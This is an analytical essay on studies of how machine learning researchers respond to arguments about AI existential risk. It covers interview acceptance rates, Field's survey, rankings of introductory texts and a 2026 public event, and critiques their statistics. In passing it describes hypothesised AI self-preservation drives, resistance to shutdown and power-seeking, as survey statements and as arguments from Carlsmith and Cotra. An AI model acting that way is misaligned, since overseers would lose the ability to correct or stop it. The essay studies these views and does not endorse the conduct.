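The 17 interviewees who thought misuse was a bigger problem than misaligned AGI could consistently accept all three steps of Gates's case. The neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig*, for example, named government surveillance and military targeting as the main risks of AI before Gates had presented any argument. They also thought climate change, a pandemic or nuclear war was much more likely than AI to make society collapse, but they then agreed completely with the alignment argument.

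Gates's question is about systems that fail to do what their designers intended, so it leaves out misuse. A system that does exactly what a dictator intends may be worse than one that works badly. Duvenaud's main concern was AI "interfacing with our current control and power structures" and systematically misinforming everyone. For people with this worry, progress on alignment alone could increase the danger, because it would make AI more useful to whoever controls it. The argument that AI could escape human control doesn't address their concern, which is about the humans who would stay in control.

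### Differences between subfields

Researchers in computer vision and NLP were more doubtful than most, while those in safety-related fields and in inference (statistical methods for drawing conclusions from data) were the most receptive. The table shows the share of each group that never accepted each argument. The groups are based on field labels that the analysts took from websites and Google Scholar profiles, and one person could have several labels. The group sizes are for the shutdown question, and a few differ slightly for alignment.

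| Subfield | People | Never accepted the alignment argument | Never accepted the instrumental incentives argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 6 | 67% | 33% |
| NLP | 11 | 58% | 45% |
| Computer vision | 19 | 57% | 47% |
| Mathematics or theory | 16 | 56% | 44% |
| Computational neuroscience or biology | 9 | 50% | 44% |
| Applications or data analysis | 19 | 42% | 42% |
| Optimization | 13 | 38% | 46% |
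| Robotics | 8 | 38% | 50% |
| Deep learning | 25 | 35% | 32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 19 | 30% | 42% |
| Near-term safety and related | 17 | 18% | 29% |
| Inference | 9 | 12% | 22% |

The groups are so small that one person changing their answer would move the computing figures by 17 percentage points and the inference figures by about 11. The gap between vision and safety researchers on alignment is 39 points, with a standard error of roughly 14. That would be fairly good evidence of a difference if someone had set out to compare those two groups, but the highest and lowest of 12 groups will look far apart even if the fields hardly differ.

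Two of the patterns also hold when researchers are labeled by what they said in their interviews. More than half of the vision and NLP researchers never accepted the alignment argument, and safety researchers were among the most receptive. The safety researchers' result isn't surprising, because the profile category included people who work on long-term AI safety as well as on privacy, fairness and robustness. For deep learning researchers, the two sets of labels give different results, so the study doesn't show what they thought as a group.

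NLP researchers also expected AGI later. Excluding wide-range answers, none of them gave a timeline of less than 50 years with either set of labels, even though GPT-3, the main example in Gates's speech, came from their field. Vision researchers were somewhat more likely than others to say that AGI would never happen.

*Interviews* reports that researchers who accepted either risk argument were quite likely to expect AGI, but expecting AGI was a weaker sign that a researcher would accept the arguments. The date they gave for AGI mattered less. Those who said under 50 years or over 200 years accepted the alignment argument more often than those in between, but answers to the shutdown question didn't show the same pattern.

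People who accepted both arguments had noticeably higher h-indices and tended to work at better-ranked universities (the rank correlation with university ranking had a magnitude of 0.37 among 67 academics). The analysts examined many correlations and warned against calling any of them significant, so this is weak evidence that more accomplished researchers found the case more convincing. Still, it counts against the idea that only inexperienced people accepted it. Familiarity with the subject may also explain some of the differences, since vision researchers were the least likely to have heard of AI safety.

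## Whether unfamiliarity with the arguments explains the doubts

The link between doubt and unfamiliarity may extend well beyond computer vision. Field's survey found that researchers who knew the vocabulary of AI safety tended to worry more than those who didn't, though the relationship was weak and a handful of safety researchers could account for most of it. Field suggested that skepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity" with the research than from disagreement with its premises. If he is right, many doubts should disappear once researchers learn the arguments.

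### What Field asked and found

Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people and got 111 responses, about 10 percent. Most recipients had published at NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers from his fellowship program.

Respondents first rated how well they knew eight terms, four from ordinary machine learning and four from AI safety, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well." The table gives the results for the safety terms. The "knew a little" column is the remainder after subtracting the two groups that Field reports from the total.

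| Term | Meaning | Never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew a little | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as survival | 63% | 16% | 21% |
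| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 15% | 8% |

In the abstract of his paper, Field writes that only 21 percent of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but the body of the paper shows that 21 percent is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. At least 37 percent had heard of it, since that many knew at least a little about it. The true share is higher if anyone chose "heard of it," because Field combines that answer with "never heard of it" in the remaining 63 percent. He makes the same mistake in his discussion section, where he gives 8 percent for coherent extrapolated volition.

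The next table shows how respondents rated Field's nine statements before the reading, on a scale where 5 means strong agreement. A moral patient is a being whose welfare matters for its own sake.

| Statement (some shortened) | Agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
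| Some present or future AIs may be moral patients | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
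| Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Seventy-seven percent of respondents thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent thought people overstate those risks. At least 20 percent must have agreed with both, which makes sense if they thought the risk was small but worth attention. So the 77 percent figure can't show that most respondents accepted the case for existential risk, although Field uses it to support his view that skeptics mostly don't disagree with the premises.

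They plainly disagreed on several premises. Only 27 percent thought existing methods could produce AGI, and academics leaned against this while safety researchers leaned toward it. Knowing the safety literature would not settle that question, because it is about what machine learning can do, and the academics were also experts on that.

### Two sets of beliefs

Field found that respondents who saw future AIs as tools without goals also tended to think that humans could always turn them off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. He calls this outlook "AI as controllable tool." People with the opposite outlook, "AI as uncontrollable agent," believe that drives for self-preservation will emerge and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

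These are groups of correlated opinions. Field drew his diagram from the statements with the strongest correlations, and connected two statements only if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. This is a reasonable way to find which opinions go together, but it doesn't show that researchers belong to two separate camps. The same diagram could come from researchers spread evenly between very relaxed and very worried.

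Respondents' outlooks also varied with when, if ever, they wanted AGI built. Those who thought humanity should build it soon gave the off-switch statement an average of 3.4, while those who thought it should never be built gave an average of 1.8. Field counts the link between preferred timing and views on risk among the strongest in his data. People who think AI is easy to control have less reason to delay it, and people who want AGI soon may be quicker to believe that it will be easy to control. Either way, people's hopes for the technology might explain their doubts at least as well as unfamiliarity with the arguments does.

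### How much weight the correlation can bear

Field bases his claim mainly on a correlation of −0.23 between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated. In his conclusion he calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but a correlation of this size accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the answers. If 86 people answered both questions, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.42 to −0.02, so the true correlation could be moderate or close to zero.

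Field also reports that 15 percent of respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of everyone else. Among those who knew the term "instrumental convergence", 29 percent expected future AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41 percent of the others.

The safety researchers complicate all of these comparisons because they know the terms from their work and are also much more worried than everyone else. Field does not say exactly how many there were, but there were probably eight. The shares he reports for each type of job (66.3, 16.3, 9.3 and 8.1 percent) fit 57, 14, 8 and 7 people out of 86. That total is lower than the sample of 111 he gives, but he also says that only 87 people reached the final third of the survey. The safety researchers' averages on the nine statements all fit seven people, so one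 of the eight probably skipped the statements.

Seven people can have a large effect on a correlation if they are extreme on both measures. Suppose that knowing the term had no connection with worry among the other 79 respondents. The correlation in the whole sample would then be

*r* = *p*(1 − *p*) × *d*₁ × *d*₂

where *p* is the safety researchers' share of the sample and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the gaps between them and everyone else on the two measures, in standard deviations. Their share is 7 in 86, or 0.081. On the "overstated" statement they scored about 1.4 standard deviations lower than the rest. The gap in knowledge takes some guessing, but if they averaged 3.5 on Field's scale from 0 to 4, it would be about 1.8 standard deviations. The result is a correlation of about −0.19, close to the one Field found. If they averaged only 3, it would be about −0.15.

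The scalable oversight figures have the same weakness. About 20 of the 86 people would have known the term, so the 15 percent of them who agreed with the off-switch statement amounts to three people. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, because their average was too low. If all seven were among the 20, three of the remaining 13 agreed, or 23 percent. That is still lower than 41 percent, but with so few people the difference has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

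Field could check this by recalculating the correlations without the safety researchers, but he doesn't report doing so. Their knowledge of the arguments could be a reason to keep them in the sample, but most of them came from one fellowship for people who want to work on AI safety, so their views can't show how an ordinary conference author would react to the same material.

The direction of causation is also unclear, even apart from the safety researchers. People who start to worry about AI may then read about it and learn the terms, while those who find the worry silly have little reason to read further. This would produce Field's correlation even if the reading changed nobody's mind.

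A skeptic could also use Field's results to argue the opposite, that people worry about AI because they don't understand how it works. The safety researchers knew less than the others about some machine learning concepts, especially difficult ones such as Markov random fields, a type of statistical model. Field explains the gap by saying that worried people are thinking about future superintelligent systems, for which such concepts matter less. If so, not knowing the other side's vocabulary is poor evidence that either group is mistaken.

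Respondents chose whether to take part, and the consent form told them that the survey would test their familiarity with AI safety concepts. Field acknowledges that people interested in safety may have been more likely to answer and skeptics less likely. His comparison of academics with industry researchers doesn't fix this, because the same selection happens within each group. The results would be most misleading if the survey missed people who know the arguments well and reject them, perhaps because they are tired of the subject and delete the email. Knowledge and worry would then look more closely connected than they are.

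### Knowing the name and knowing the idea

Field's measure also can't distinguish people who don't know an argument from people who don't know its name. In his survey, 43 percent of respondents had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Much of machine learning consists of doing this, so many of those respondents had probably done it under another name.

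Researchers could also easily accept the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term. Of the nine statements, the closest to it is the one about self-preservation drives. 51 percent agreed with that statement, although 63 percent had at most heard of the term. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14 percent of the sample accepted something like the idea without knowing much about the term. Academics averaged 3.35 on this statement and safety researchers 3.71, a small gap compared with the one on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. Some safety researchers may have disliked the word "spontaneously" in the statement, since the argument is that such drives follow from having a goal and being able to plan.

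### People who heard the arguments in full

The Gates interviews are a better test in one respect, because the interviewees didn't need to know the arguments beforehand. Even under the study's generous counting rule, about 40 percent of those who answered never accepted the alignment argument, and about as many never accepted the argument about shutdown. An hour's conversation can't teach someone the literature, but the interviewees had at least heard the basic argument and could ask about anything they didn't follow. Field's respondents also barely changed their views after a short reading.

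Before the interviews, 76 percent of the researchers had heard of AI safety and 41 percent had heard of AI alignment. In the June 2022 talk, Gates warned that those who had heard of alignment couldn't necessarily define it.

People who had heard of alignment were only modestly more likely to accept the argument. Thirty people who had never heard the term accepted the argument when Gates presented it. By rough arithmetic, that is a little over half of the newcomers, compared with a little under two-thirds of those who knew the term. The gap is about 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about the same size. Acceptance was slightly more clearly linked to having heard of AI safety, but that link was also weak (a rank correlation of 0.19, *p* = 0.07). In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates concluded that people who had heard of either were "weakly but fairly robustly"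 more likely to be sympathetic to the risk arguments.

Part of this may come from what people work on. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards, were more likely than others to have heard of alignment and were fairly receptive to the alignment argument. They may have read more about safety, but they also work with systems that find unexpected ways to earn a reward, and people who have seen this happen need less persuading that a CEO AI might do it too.

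A larger data set gives a similar result to Field's. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* used answers that AI Impacts collected between June and August 2022. Researchers who said they had thought more about machines that could outperform human workers were more likely to see an existential risk and to want more safety research. The question was about how much people had thought about the subject, so knowing certain words does not fully explain the result. But as with Field's data, the cause could run the other way, because worried people have more reason to think about the subject.

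The results by seniority fit Field's explanation less well. In the AI Impacts data, researchers with five years of experience or less were more concerned than their seniors, and Hobbhahn had a similar impression from his conversations with academics. But in the Gates interviews, senior researchers were more likely to have heard of alignment. If knowing the arguments were the main cause of concern, senior researchers should have been more worried. The samples differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

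Unfamiliarity probably explains some doubts, such as the objections that nobody would program an AI to want to survive and that AI will never be conscious. Field blames some of the confusion on public discussion that presents the danger as something out of *The Terminator*, and one of his respondents listed as the top misconception about catastrophic risk the movie idea of conscious machines out to eliminate humans. A clear explanation can correct these mistakes, but it will do much less to persuade someone who understands the shutdown argument and thinks human oversight will be good enough.

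Field took his nine statements from objections in 42 of the Gates transcripts, so the two studies are not independent. The off-switch objection, for example, is in Field's survey because it came up in the interviews, so its presence there can't confirm that the interviews found the right list of objections. The levels of agreement are new evidence, since Field put the statements to a new sample. But he could only find clusters among the opinions on his list. If Gates's way of presenting the case drew out more objections about control than about, say, corporate power, Field's two outlooks would reflect that.

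### What people mean by "AI safety" and "alignment"

Familiarity is also hard to measure because researchers use terms like "AI safety" for different things. A self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian and a medical program that works badly for some patients are both safety problems in the ordinary sense. Researchers who work on such problems can truthfully say they have heard of AI safety, or work on it, without having encountered an argument about AGI.

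Terminology caused confusion when Gates asked interviewees whether they would work on alignment. Some said they already worked on safety, meaning privacy, robustness or fairness in existing systems, and the analysts had to create a separate tag for this answer. Gates also noticed that some people took alignment to mean ethics. In the talk, Gates called the field "AI alignment research," "long-term AI safety research," and AI or machine learning safety "that scales to advanced systems," so newcomers had to learn several names for the same field.

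The meanings have also changed. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* is by a writer who noted in a 2021 PhD thesis that "AI safety" had until recently been the usual name for technical work on existential risk, and that "AI alignment" was becoming more popular and was more specific to that risk. More recently, a researcher told the writer, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff." The writer thinks this person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

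*What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that the boundaries of AI safety affect which research gets priority and whose concerns institutions consider. A researcher may object to "AI safety" because they think it focuses narrowly on extinction at the expense of harms that people already suffer, but still think the argument about shutdown is correct.

These changes make it risky to compare the two studies. In 2022, 41 percent of Gates's interviewees had heard of alignment, while in Field's survey 67 percent knew at least a little about the alignment problem. Awareness probably grew between the studies, but Field's sample included more people with an interest in safety, and some of his respondents may have taken alignment to mean the everyday work of getting chatbots to follow instructions.

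The term "catastrophic risk" is also ambiguous. When Field asked about misconceptions, one respondent wrote that the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways," and another described slow damage from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Both could agree that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks while doubting that an AI would ever resist being switched off.

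This confusion may have hidden a real effect of knowledge. If many people who say they know about alignment are thinking of something else, the measured link between knowledge and worry will be weaker than the true one. Field could get a better measure by asking respondents to explain in their own words why a system might avoid being switched off, and comparing the views of those who could and those who couldn't.

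## Which texts researchers preferred, and whether reading them changed minds

If researchers doubt the risk arguments mainly because they don't know them, a good introduction should reduce their doubt. Gates and Burns asked conference authors to rate eight introductions, and Field tested whether a short reading changed researchers' beliefs. The ratings suggest what these readers liked and disliked, but neither study shows that any of the texts persuaded researchers.

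### The eight introductions

Each participant in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* went through all eight, which Gates and Burns expected to take about three and a half hours. Participants rated each one from 1 to 7 for liking, agreement and informativeness. Most of the texts got 28 ratings and a few got 29 or 30. Gates and Burns combined the three scales into this order, starting with the favorite:

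1. Jacob Steinhardt, *More Is Different for AI* (2022), the introduction and first three posts. Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, argues that future systems will differ in kind from current ones and that thought experiments can help researchers anticipate how.
2. Vael Gates, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (2022), the first 48 minutes. This is the Stanford talk, in which Gates presented the case for AI risk and the interviewees' reactions to it.
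3. Sam Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* (2022). Bowman makes the case in the title to colleagues in his own field.
4. John Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment* (2021). Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, answers common doubts, such as whether alignment will solve itself as models improve.
5. Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014). Russell argues that a system optimizing an incomplete objective may push whatever its designers left out to extreme values.
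6. Paul Christiano, *Current work in AI Alignment* (2019). Christiano, an alignment researcher, divides the problem into parts and describes the research on each.
7. Ajeya Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021). Cotra compares training an AI to a child hiring an adult to run a company, when dishonest candidates can interview as well as honest ones.
8. Joe Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (2021), the first 37 minutes of a talk. Carlsmith, a philosopher, argues step by step that people will have reasons to build capable planning systems, that some of these may seek power, and that humans could permanently lose control.

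Participants also received three pages of forecasts about AI, which they did not rate. The ranking varied somewhat between the three scales. Names joined by "and" in the table had roughly equal ratings.

| Scale | Order, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| Liking | Steinhardt; Gates; Schulman, Russell and Bowman; Christiano and Cotra; Carlsmith |
| Agreement (Christiano not listed) | Steinhardt; Bowman, Schulman, Gates and Russell; Cotra and Carlsmith |
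| Informativeness | Steinhardt; Gates; Bowman; Cotra, Christiano, Schulman and Russell; Carlsmith |

Steinhardt came first on every scale, and Carlsmith came last or tied for last. Cotra placed low overall. Readers agreed with her essay less than with Russell's or Schulman's but found it about as informative.

Gates and Burns thought the essays and talks by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith were excellent, and noted that effective altruists, whose movement supports much AI safety work, tend to like them too. Gates and Burns concluded that texts popular in that movement "may not work well for ML researchers," and recommended more short technical primers, more published papers, and more lists of problems that machine learning researchers could start on immediately.

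### How reliable the ranking is

In the comments under *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, a reader checked whether chance could explain Steinhardt's lead over Gates. Steinhardt averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates 5.4, each with 29 ratings and a standard error of 0.2. If the ratings came from two separate groups of people, the test statistic would be

*t* = (5.7 − 5.4) / √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.06

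which gives a *p*-value of about 0.29. In other words, if researchers in general liked the two equally, about 29 percent of samples this size would still show a gap at least this large. Gates replied that they wouldn't have expected a significant difference from those numbers.

But the ratings came from the same people, so a paired test would be more suitable. Some people give high marks to everything and others rarely go above 4. A paired test subtracts each person's rating of one text from their rating of the other and checks whether the average difference is zero, so general generosity cancels out. If *ρ* is the correlation between people's ratings of the two texts, and both have the same standard error, the statistic becomes

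*t* = 1.06 / √(1 − *ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.5, *t* would be 1.5 and *p* about 0.14. The correlation would have to be at least about 0.73 for *p* to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. It could also be negative, if the people who loved Steinhardt's essays tended to dislike Gates's talk. The evidence for a difference would then be even weaker than the reader calculated.

Gates considered a fuller analysis but wasn't sure how to handle three ratings per text from each person, and published summary statistics and the raw data instead. The same reader suggested averaging each person's three ratings first, which would allow a paired test. An analyst would also have to correct for the number of comparisons, because eight texts make 28 pairs, and one or two would probably look significant by chance even if readers liked all eight equally. The order of neighboring texts is therefore unreliable,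 though Steinhardt's first place on all three scales and Carlsmith's low places are less likely to be due to chance.

The pilot had other problems that a larger sample would not fix. Everyone received the texts in the same order: Russell and Bowman, Steinhardt, Carlsmith, Cotra, Christiano, Gates, Schulman. Tiredness alone can't explain the ranking, because Gates's talk came seventh in the sequence and second in the ratings. But Carlsmith's talk may have seemed more abstract because it came straight after Steinhardt's posts, and Cotra's essay followed with a related argument. The reading list also described Steinhardt's posts as "different styles of thinking about future AI systems" and Carlsmith's talk as a more in-depth argument that advanced AI is a serious risk, which gave skeptical readers a reason to be wary before the talk began. Gates and Burns could have separated the effect of a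 text from the effect of its position by varying the order between participants.

Participants could also see who had written each text, and may have favored those by Steinhardt, Bowman, Schulman and Russell because all four are established AI researchers. Gates's talk came second even though Gates wasn't a machine learning researcher, which suggests that reputation wasn't the only factor. But participants knew that Gates was running the study, and some may have been reluctant to give the organizer's talk a low rating. The talk was also about researchers like them, and they may have enjoyed hearing what their colleagues think whether or not they accepted the argument for risk.

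### What readers disliked

Gates and Burns found the same few complaints in many of the written comments. Readers disliked philosophical approaches, a focus on existential risk, and an emphasis on fear. They wanted to hear from AI researchers, and they wanted texts to be realistic instead of speculative and to provide empirical evidence.

The request for evidence is an objection to the argument itself. Readers who asked to see a system resist being shut down had found a real gap, since Gates had admitted in 2022 that existing systems did not do this. The preference for AI researchers as authors is less directly relevant, because an argument isn't weaker when a philosopher makes it. Still, a reader who can't check every step of a long argument has some reason to put more trust in people who build the systems.

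The complaint about philosophy is harder to interpret, because Steinhardt was defending philosophy. He contrasts an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, with a philosophical one, which uses thought experiments about very advanced systems. In *More Is Different for AI*, he writes that most machine learning researchers significantly underrate philosophy, that philosophers underrate empirical data, and that neither approach is satisfactory. *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (Steinhardt, 2022) starts from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that changes in quantity can produce unexpected new kinds of behavior. *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (Steinhardt, 2022) applies this to AI systems, which can gain abilities that nobody designed simply because developers make them larger.

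In the comments under the first of these posts, a reader objected that all of Steinhardt's evidence for such jumps came from engineering, and asked for evidence that philosophy made better predictions. Steinhardt replied that the two approaches had different strengths. He thought the default in machine learning was about 95 percent empiricism and 5 percent philosophy, and wanted something closer to an even split. The researchers who complained about philosophical approaches still gave Steinhardt their highest average rating, even though he wanted much more philosophy in their field. Perhaps they didn't mind thought experiments from someone who started with results they recognized. Steinhardt had worked in machine learning since 2011 and presented his conclusions partly as a response to what he had seen there.

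### Field's reading experiment

Field tested persuasion more directly, by repeating his nine statements after a reading of less than five minutes. Each person read one of these passages, assigned at random:

- An excerpt from Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, chosen as a summary of alignment worries from a highly respected expert.
- An excerpt from *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a well-known warning that is mostly about other technologies.
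- An excerpt from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, with a vivid and emotional scenario set in the near future.
- A WIRED article by Will Knight, *A New Trick Could Block the Malicious Use of AI*, which served as the baseline.

Random assignment lets Field compare the change in each group with the change among people who read the WIRED article. This comparison removes any change that everyone shows the second time they answer, whatever they have read.

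After the reading, people were slightly less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated and slightly more likely to think researchers should be concerned about them. But the changes were too small for Field to conclude that the passages had caused them, and he found no statistically significant differences between the passages. He also asked people whether the arguments and evidence in their passage were "plausible and convincing." Russell's excerpt got the most favorable response, and Field concluded that texts backed by experts were generally better received than alarming scenarios or the news article. Since the differences were not significant, that conclusion is tentative and needs testing in a larger study.

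Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. With so few, Field was unlikely to detect anything but a large effect. The smallest difference in average change between two groups that a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting is roughly

*d* = 2.8 × *σ* × √(2(1 − *r*)) × √(2/*n*)

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the answers, *r* is the correlation between people's answers before and after reading, and *n* is the number of people in each group. The factor of 2.8 combines the usual 5 percent significance threshold with the 80 percent chance of detection. For the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, *σ* was 1.19. If *r* was 0.8, which is plausible when people answer the same question twice within minutes, *d* is about 0.64 points on the five-point scale. If *r* was only 0.6, it is about 0.9.

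An effect of 0.64 would mean that, of every 100 people who read Russell, about 64 moved one point further toward concern than they would have after reading WIRED. Academics and safety researchers started 1.7 points apart on this statement, so a few minutes of reading would have had to close more than a third of that gap for Field to have a good chance of detecting the effect.

A smaller effect, such as one reader in five moving a single step, would still be a good result for five minutes' reading. With 22 people per group, Field would have had about one chance in seven of detecting it. He would have needed about 220 people per group, or nearly 900 in total, for an 80 percent chance. At the rate people answered and continued with his survey, that would have taken more than 11,000 invitations.

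Combining the three warning passages and comparing them with the baseline lowers the detectable difference a little, to about 0.5. A simple before-and-after comparison of all 87 people is much more sensitive. It could have detected an average change of about 0.23, so Field would probably have seen a change much larger than that. But this comparison includes the WIRED readers and can't show which passage worked. Checking all nine statements for each of the six possible pairs of passages means making 54 comparisons, and two or three would probably reach significance by chance.

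Field suggests that the similar reactions to very different passages support his division of researchers into two robust worldviews, and that people may be defensive about their beliefs. His data fit that explanation, but also a modest effect that his sample was too small to detect. People who have just rated a statement may also repeat their answer to be consistent, and some arguments may take longer than five minutes to sink in. Some people also stopped partway through the survey, and if they did so because they disliked an alarming passage, those who remained would no longer be a random group.

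Field also asked what people found most implausible or problematic in the reading, and several of the answers he selected resemble the complaints in the pilot. One reader called their passage "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events" and said it had no evidence. Another said that anyone who extended the trend in computer chips far enough would predict transistors smaller than the Planck length, which is far smaller than an atom. A third compared predictions based on orders of magnitude of improvement with older claims that a chip with as many transistors as the brain has neurons would be as intelligent as a human.

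The complaints about extrapolation fit Aschenbrenner best, since he bases his forecast on orders-of-magnitude growth, though Field doesn't match these comments to specific passages. The transistor example is a good reason not to expect any trend to continue forever, but it is a weaker reply to a forecast about the next few years. The comparison with the brain is a stronger objection, because it gives a reason to doubt that more computing power would produce general intelligence at all.

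### An audience that changed its mind

A live event at Harvard in March 2026 had a clearer effect on people's answers, though most of the audience were not machine learning researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys from before and after a talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The talk was based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, answered counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35, and then took audience questions.

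Of roughly 180 people there, 89 completed both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies continued largely unimpeded. Afterwards, 29 people chose a higher range, 6 chose a lower one and 54 kept the same range. The average estimate, using the middle of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

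The people who already knew the arguments moved least.

| How much people had heard or read before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The table omits one person, who had heard nothing before. The "experts" rated their own knowledge of the risk arguments as expert level, and did not necessarily work in machine learning. Only two of the ten experts changed their answer, so the group's downward movement could easily be chance. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have found one of Kestin's counterarguments persuasive: language models learn from human writing, so they may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have.

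Newcomers moved furthest, which gives some support to the idea that unfamiliarity keeps people from worrying. But before the event, people who knew more about the subject were not significantly more worried than those who knew less. Afterwards they were less worried on average, because the newcomers had overtaken them. Field found the opposite in his survey of researchers. However, the audience had all chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and many skeptics who knew the arguments well probably stayed away.

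The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the event itself. Participants answered the same questions before and after listening to Soares, so they could guess which way he hoped their answers would move, though the surveys were anonymous. Forty people filled in only the first survey, and if they were less impressed than those who stayed, the average change is too high. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two people who reported the results.

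Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. It rose most, by 0.8 points, among people with little prior knowledge. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign of greater clarity, but hearing one persuasive speaker for an hour may also make newcomers more certain than they should be.

The event still shows what Field's experiment could have missed. Soares had about an hour with a willing audience and could answer objections, whereas Field's participants were busy people who had answered an email and spent a few minutes reading passages. Only 8 of the 89 people were faculty or academic researchers in any subject, so repeating the event at a machine learning conference, with some attendees randomly assigned to a different talk, would be a much better test of how researchers respond.

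### Liking a text and being persuaded by it

The pilot did not measure whether the texts changed researchers' minds, and one commenter under *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* asked how far each text had shifted people's views on existential risk. The commenter added that some of the better-liked authors were less insistent on the risk, while Cotra and Carlsmith, who were the most direct about it, did badly. Steinhardt hardly discusses existential risk, and only the last of his assigned posts deals at any length with how a system could become dangerous. A researcher can agree that larger systems will surprise people without changing their opinion of AI risk.

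Readers rated Gates's talk highly even though much of it was about alignment and the danger of advanced AI, which suggests they weren't simply rewarding authors for claiming less. But Gates also spent much of the talk reporting what other researchers thought, and someone who rejects the case for risk can still find that report interesting and accurate.

With eight texts, the pilot can't separate these explanations. Cotra and Carlsmith were the most direct about existential risk, but they relied heavily on abstract argument and were less established as machine learning researchers than most of the others. Any of these differences could have lowered their ratings. Gates and Burns would have learned more by testing several versions of the same text, changing only the author's name in one, the amount of empirical evidence in another, and the strength of the conclusion in a third.

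Ratings can still be useful when researchers can't easily measure changes of mind. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness* (2007), a study of persuasive messages, concludes that people's judgments of a message's effectiveness are valuable for developing messages. Someone who finds a text convincing is probably more likely to be persuaded by it than someone who doesn't, but the text with the higher average rating doesn't necessarily persuade more people.

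For example, suppose readers of a cautious text raise their estimate of the risk by one percentage point for every point of liking above 4, while readers of a more direct text raise theirs by one percentage point for every point above 0. The average liking is 5.7 for the cautious text and 4.5 for the direct one. For both texts, the people who like it more change their minds more. But the average increase is 1.7 percentage points for the cautious text and 4.5 for the direct one, because the direct text gives people more to change their minds about, so choosing the better-liked text would mean choosing the less persuasive one.

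Field's experiment can't settle whether this happens with AI risk. Russell's excerpt got the best rating for plausibility, but beliefs barely changed, so a good rating doesn't guarantee a large effect. Field couldn't tell the effects of the four passages apart, so he couldn't check whether the most plausible passage was also the most persuasive. Even studies designed to compare arguments can be hard to interpret. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of the American public whose results were so confusing that its organizers ended up running four versions.

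### Whether to test for persuasiveness

Another commenter under *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* objected that the pilot's purpose rested on "a risky presupposition" that the arguments were correct and only the framing needed work. They had skimmed the participants' written answers, and many of the researchers seemed to know the basic ideas about safety but not accept them, for reasons the study hadn't fully drawn out. They thought effective altruists should find out why knowledgeable people disagreed before spending so much on AI safety, and found it suspicious how little intellectual credit the movement gave to AI researchers outside it.

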